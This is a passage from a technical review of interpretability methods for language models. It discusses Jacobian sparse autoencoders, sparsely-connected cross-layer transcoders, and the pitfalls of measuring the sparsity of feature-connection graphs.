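Another query subcomponent is active on verbs such as "is" and "seems". Its strongest weights are to key subcomponents for "it" and "there". It matters in "there is", but in "she is" it is active and usually unimportant, because neither key is present. The weights correctly identify which keys it interacts with, but whether those keys are present depends on the text.

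For most subcomponents, then, the weights alone are not enough to show interactions. The decomposition itself depended on running the model on text, and the model must be run again to find which 205 subcomponents matter at a token. Braun and colleagues also draw connections between layers using slopes measured on a particular prompt, which can misjudge large effects. They acknowledge that the resulting graphs show how strongly one part influenced another but do not specify the function that relates them.

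### Features with few connections

Sparse autoencoders find features that are rarely active, but one feature may still depend slightly on thousands of others. The number of connections depends partly on which features we choose. In the layer above, y₁ and y₂ each depend on both inputs, which makes four connections. If we instead describe the output by y₁ + y₂ and y₁ − y₂, which equal 2x₁ and 2x₂, there are only two.

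Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train for such descriptions. They place one autoencoder before an MLP layer and one after it, and minimize

error before the layer + error after the layer + λ × sum of |slopes| / k²

Each slope is the change in an output feature per unit of change in an input feature, and the table of all slopes is called the Jacobian. Each autoencoder allows only k features to be active for each token, so with k = 32 there are at most 1,024 slopes to calculate per token. A full table for 32,000 features on each side would have about a billion. The constant λ sets how strongly training discourages connections.

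In language models with up to 410 million parameters, this greatly reduced the number of large slopes. The autoencoders reconstructed activations only slightly worse, and their features were about as interpretable as usual. The slopes were also much sparser in trained models than in models with random weights, so the method detects something that training produced.

A small slope could still hide a large effect, for example when a unit has saturated. Farnik and colleagues checked this by lowering input features by 1, a sizeable change given a median activation of 2.5. In 97.7 per cent of pairs, the output changed by nearly the amount predicted from the slope. Most slopes are close to zero, so much of this agreement must come from barely connected pairs, but a hidden effect would be most misleading in those pairs.

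The slopes are a form of effective connectivity. They can change from token to token, and Farnik and colleagues calculate them only between features active at a given token. Finding the connections therefore still requires running the model. The method also covers only one MLP layer at a time.

Drori (2025), in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, aimed for connections that do not depend on the input. The method gives each virtual weight between features a switch, so that

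input to a later feature = sum of (switch × virtual weight × activation of an earlier feature)

Training optimizes the features and switches together and penalizes switches that are on. After training, two features are either always connected or never connected. The remaining weights can be negative, so the graph includes inhibitory connections, which filters based on co-activation can miss.

Of the methods in this section, this one comes closest to making the weights sufficient to show the interactions, but the results so far are weak. In Pythia-70M, errors grew from layer to layer, and many features stopped activating. One feature, for capitalized words after "of", had 169 incoming connections, mostly from features for "of" in different contexts. A single feature for "of" could have replaced most of them. Drori doubts that the graph gives much more insight than the largest virtual weights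 of ordinary autoencoders.

Inactive features can also make a graph look sparser than it is. *SCALAR* (2025) warns that adding them improves any score that divides the number of connections by the number possible. If 20 features have 100 connections to 20 others, a quarter of the 400 possible connections exist. Adding 20 inactive features to each side reduces the share to about 6 per cent, although the number of connections stays the same. Drori avoids this by counting connections per active feature.

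The graph does not include attention. The method copies attention patterns from the original model on each input, so the fixed connections do not show why information moves from one token to another. In a comment on the post, Drori suggests a version that would take less compute, but it would depend even more on the original model's activations because it would use them to decide which features should be active.

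The sparse graph also describes a replacement for the model, and the Copenhagen example suggested that cross-layer transcoders can skip steps that the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical network with known connections. Drori trains the sparse version to stay close to an ordinary cross-layer transcoder, but this doesn't help if the ordinary one already skips them.
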